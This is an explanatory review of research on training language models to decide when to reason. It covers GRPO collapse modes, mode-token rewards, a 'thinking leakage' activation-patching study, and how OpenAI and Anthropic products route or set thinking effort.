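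Training on maths alone also easily destroyed the policy, and the model began to reason on essentially everything. On 1,000 everyday prompts, it reasoned on every prompt that needed it, but only about half of the prompts it reasoned on did. Presumably the model had learned from the maths training that reasoning helps, and applied this to ordinary queries. The researchers prevented this by excluding from the loss, during the maths stage, the token that determines whether the model thinks.

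In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite collapse in a model that answers questions about documents. They first fine-tuned it on both a thinking and a non-thinking response to every question, so the examples didn't show it when to think. When they trained it further with ordinary GRPO, it soon answered every question, however complex, without thinking.

Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO spreads the reward for a response over its tokens. Suppose a direct answer of 20 tokens and a reasoned answer of 400 are both correct and receive the same reward. If training divides that reward by length, the token that sets the direct mode gets 20 times as much as the token that sets the thinking mode. The same division reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so GRPO can also make responses longer. Which effect is larger could depend on how often the model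 is right.

Their remedy gives the mode token its own reward. Early in training, this reward favours uncertainty, so the model keeps trying both modes. Later it favours a confident choice, with more weight on the mode that has been more accurate for that question. Small samples make that comparison unreliable. If thinking succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts and direct answering in its only attempt, the raw percentages would favour answering directly. The researchers therefore added rules for such cases, including one favouring the direct mode when both modes do well. These rules bring back some human judgement about which questions need thought, although the researchers present the method as free of it.

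### Selectivity outside maths

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues complained that researchers test methods of this kind largely on maths-heavy benchmarks. It is therefore unclear whether models still reason more often on harder questions when those questions are scientific or open-ended. This matters because people mostly ask about things other than maths. On ByteDance's production traffic, one AdaCoT model reasoned on only 3.18% of queries.

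Their own method, which trains only the token that opens or skips the thinking section, had uneven results even on maths:

| Model | Problems | Gain from thinking, before training | Thinking rate, after fine-tuning | Thinking rate, after training the choice | Accuracy, after training the choice | Accuracy expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 18.1 points | 69.8% | 31.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
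| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 33.3 points | 72.9% | 93.8% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 12.5 points | 53.5% | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 49.0 points | 59.2% | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | MATH-500 | 15.4 points | 40.9% | 25.5% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | AIME 2024 | 32.1 points | 39.8% | 21.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

The last column is what the original model would score if it thought as often as the fine-tuned model, but on randomly chosen problems within the set. This is only a rough standard, since fine-tuning may have changed how accurate the model is with and without thinking.

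Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest evidence that a correctness reward can teach a model when to reason. After fine-tuning, it thought about equally often on the easier and harder problem sets. After training with that reward on whether to think, it thought on a third of the easier problems and nearly all of the hard ones. Within each set, however, its choices were little better than random. It seems to have learned to recognise competition problems more than to judge which individual problems need reasoning.

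EXAONE, a small model from LG, instead thought slightly less often on AIME than on MATH-500, although thinking would have helped it twice as much on AIME. It still did better on both sets than it would have by choosing at random when to think, so it may have picked suitable problems within each.

The method rewards each mode by comparing its success on a problem with its average success across the batch, which helps explain why the models did not think more on AIME. Thinking is rewarded mainly where it helps more than usual, and gets little credit for helping on nearly every problem. This comparison also cancels the small bonus for direct answers, because the bonus multiplies all of that mode's scores by the same number, which does not change how they compare with their average.

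The models' choices about when to reason carried over only partly to other subjects. After training, Qwen3-8B reasoned on 67% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and scored 55.4%, close to the 58.8% it had scored when it always reasoned. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, it reasoned on 55% and scored 35.4%, down from 49.5%. Neither set includes the essays, advice and everyday questions where raters' preferences would matter most.

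### Longer answers without a rater

Rater bias is an obvious possible cause when preference training makes answers longer and adds more phrases like "wait, let me check". *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026) is a useful control because the same changes appeared when no rater was involved.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on maths problems with the thinking mode switched off. A program checked the final answer, and the reward depended on nothing else. They also averaged the loss over tokens instead of over responses, which avoids the division by length that can inflate answers in GRPO. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems:

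| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reflection words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, before training | 0.17 | 2,700 | 1.3 |
| Thinking off, after training | 0.43 | 7,200 | 13.0 |
| Thinking on, before training | 0.74 | 16,000–18,000 | about 120–130 |

The length and reflection figures for thinking mode are ranges across all three model sizes. The smaller models changed in the same direction, but by less.

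Training seems to have brought back a behaviour the model already had. Switching thinking off in Qwen3 only places an empty thinking section at the start of the response, so the model can still reason at length. The researchers call the return of this long reasoning "thinking leakage".

They tested this by looking at activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. Their test had four steps:

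1. Give the original model the same text twice, once after the thinking-mode prompt and once after the no-thinking prompt, and record how its activations differ.
2. At each layer, find eight directions that capture much of this difference. Together they form a small "think subspace" of the thousands of directions in which activations can vary.
3. Let the trained model write solutions with thinking off. At each token, run the original model on the same text and copy its activations in those eight directions into the trained model, leaving everything else unchanged.
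4. See how much of the improvement disappears.

In this test, accuracy was 0.411 for the trained model and 0.189 for the original. The swap cut the trained model's accuracy to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain, and shortened its responses from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Swapping the eight directions in which activations varied most removed only 22% of the gain, and swapping eight random directions removed none. The reverse swap, from the trained model into the original, transferred half of the gain.

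Each condition had only 180 responses, so the percentages are approximate. But the contrast with the control directions is large, and a second experiment gave a consistent result. When the researchers exaggerated the changes training had made to the model's weights, it began to write the marker that closes a thinking section, although it had never opened one. Its accuracy rose as high as 0.72, still below the 0.74 that the original model reached by thinking.

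#### Why the reward favoured reflective text

GRPO does not reward length or reflection directly. It samples several responses to each problem, five in this experiment. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A correct response gets an advantage of +1.79 if the other four are wrong, but only +0.45 if three of the others are also correct. Correct responses therefore have more influence on training when the problem is hard.

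The researchers used the original model's probabilities to score how much each response resembled that model's thinking mode. Correct responses with larger advantages scored higher, but this could be because hard problems call for more careful text. Comparing responses to the same problem is more informative, and in that comparison the correct responses scored 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points higher than the wrong ones.

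A single training step with these advantages moved the model's activations slightly towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the advantages among the responses to each problem, the activations moved slightly the other way. So the shift depended on which responses were correct, not just on training with that set of responses.

This is close to the mechanism that the learned-policy explanation proposes. Reflective responses were more often right, so rewarding correct answers made the model more reflective. An increase in "wait"s therefore doesn't show rater bias by itself, and it helps to check whether accuracy also rose. Accuracy more than doubled here, whereas in *From Lists to Emojis* the share of responses with bold text rose many times over while maths accuracy barely changed.

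The experiment does not show that the model learned when to reason, because every training problem was a maths problem. It also makes the gain from reasoning harder to measure. Before training, switching off thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME by 57 points. If its accuracy with thinking stayed the same, the drop after training would be only 31 points. Reasoning would look less valuable because the model had moved some of it into the answer.

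### Routers and adaptive thinking

In commercial products, a component separate from the answering model may control whether a query gets reasoning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each query to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. If a user got an instant reply to a greeting and a slow one to a proof, the difference came from the router's policy.

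OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists three signals used to train the router: when users switch models, how often they prefer the responses, and measured correctness. A router could learn from correctness to use the reasoning model where reasoning improves the answer, but it could also learn from preference rates to use that model where its answers merely look better. Switching is ambiguous, since a user might leave the fast model because it was wrong or the reasoning model because it was slow. OpenAI does not give the weight of each signal, so its description fits both the learned-policy and the rater-bias explanations.

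Users' preferences can also favour less reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 thinks, after some complained about slow answers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In January 2026, it shortened two of the thinking settings for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Unlike annotators who compare finished answers in ordinary preference training, ChatGPT users experience the wait, which adds a negative term for delay to the formula for the advantage of reasoning. On Scale AI's platform, however, users favoured responses that had taken longer to load, so the direction of the effect may depend on the product and the length of the wait.

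In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. A model's current length and formatting habits may therefore reflect both raters' preferences and corrections for them.

Cost also affects how much reasoning users see. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. Those users then saw less reasoning, for a reason unrelated to what any model had learned.

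OpenAI had planned to merge the router's functions into a single model and has moved partly in that direction. GPT-5.1 Instant, from November 2025, could do some reasoning on harder questions by itself, while a router still chose between models in the automatic setting. By October 2026, users of GPT-6 set the level of thinking with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers can also set whether ChatGPT adds thinking automatically when they have chosen instant answers. The page does not explain how OpenAI trained that automatic choice.

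Anthropic leaves more of the choice to the model. Its developer guide, *Steering thinking*, says that Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, based on where it judges that reasoning will help. The guide describes a learned policy but does not identify the reward that produced it. The choice also depends on an effort setting. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic told developers that the model would almost always think at the default setting and might skip thinking on simpler problems at lower ones. An outside test at the default setting would therefore have found very little selective thinking to explain.

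The choice is also harder to observe in GPT-6, which since October 2026 has been able to begin answering while it is still thinking and then add to the answer. Checking whether a thought comes before the answer would no longer capture its reasoning policy, because it can think further after the user has started reading.
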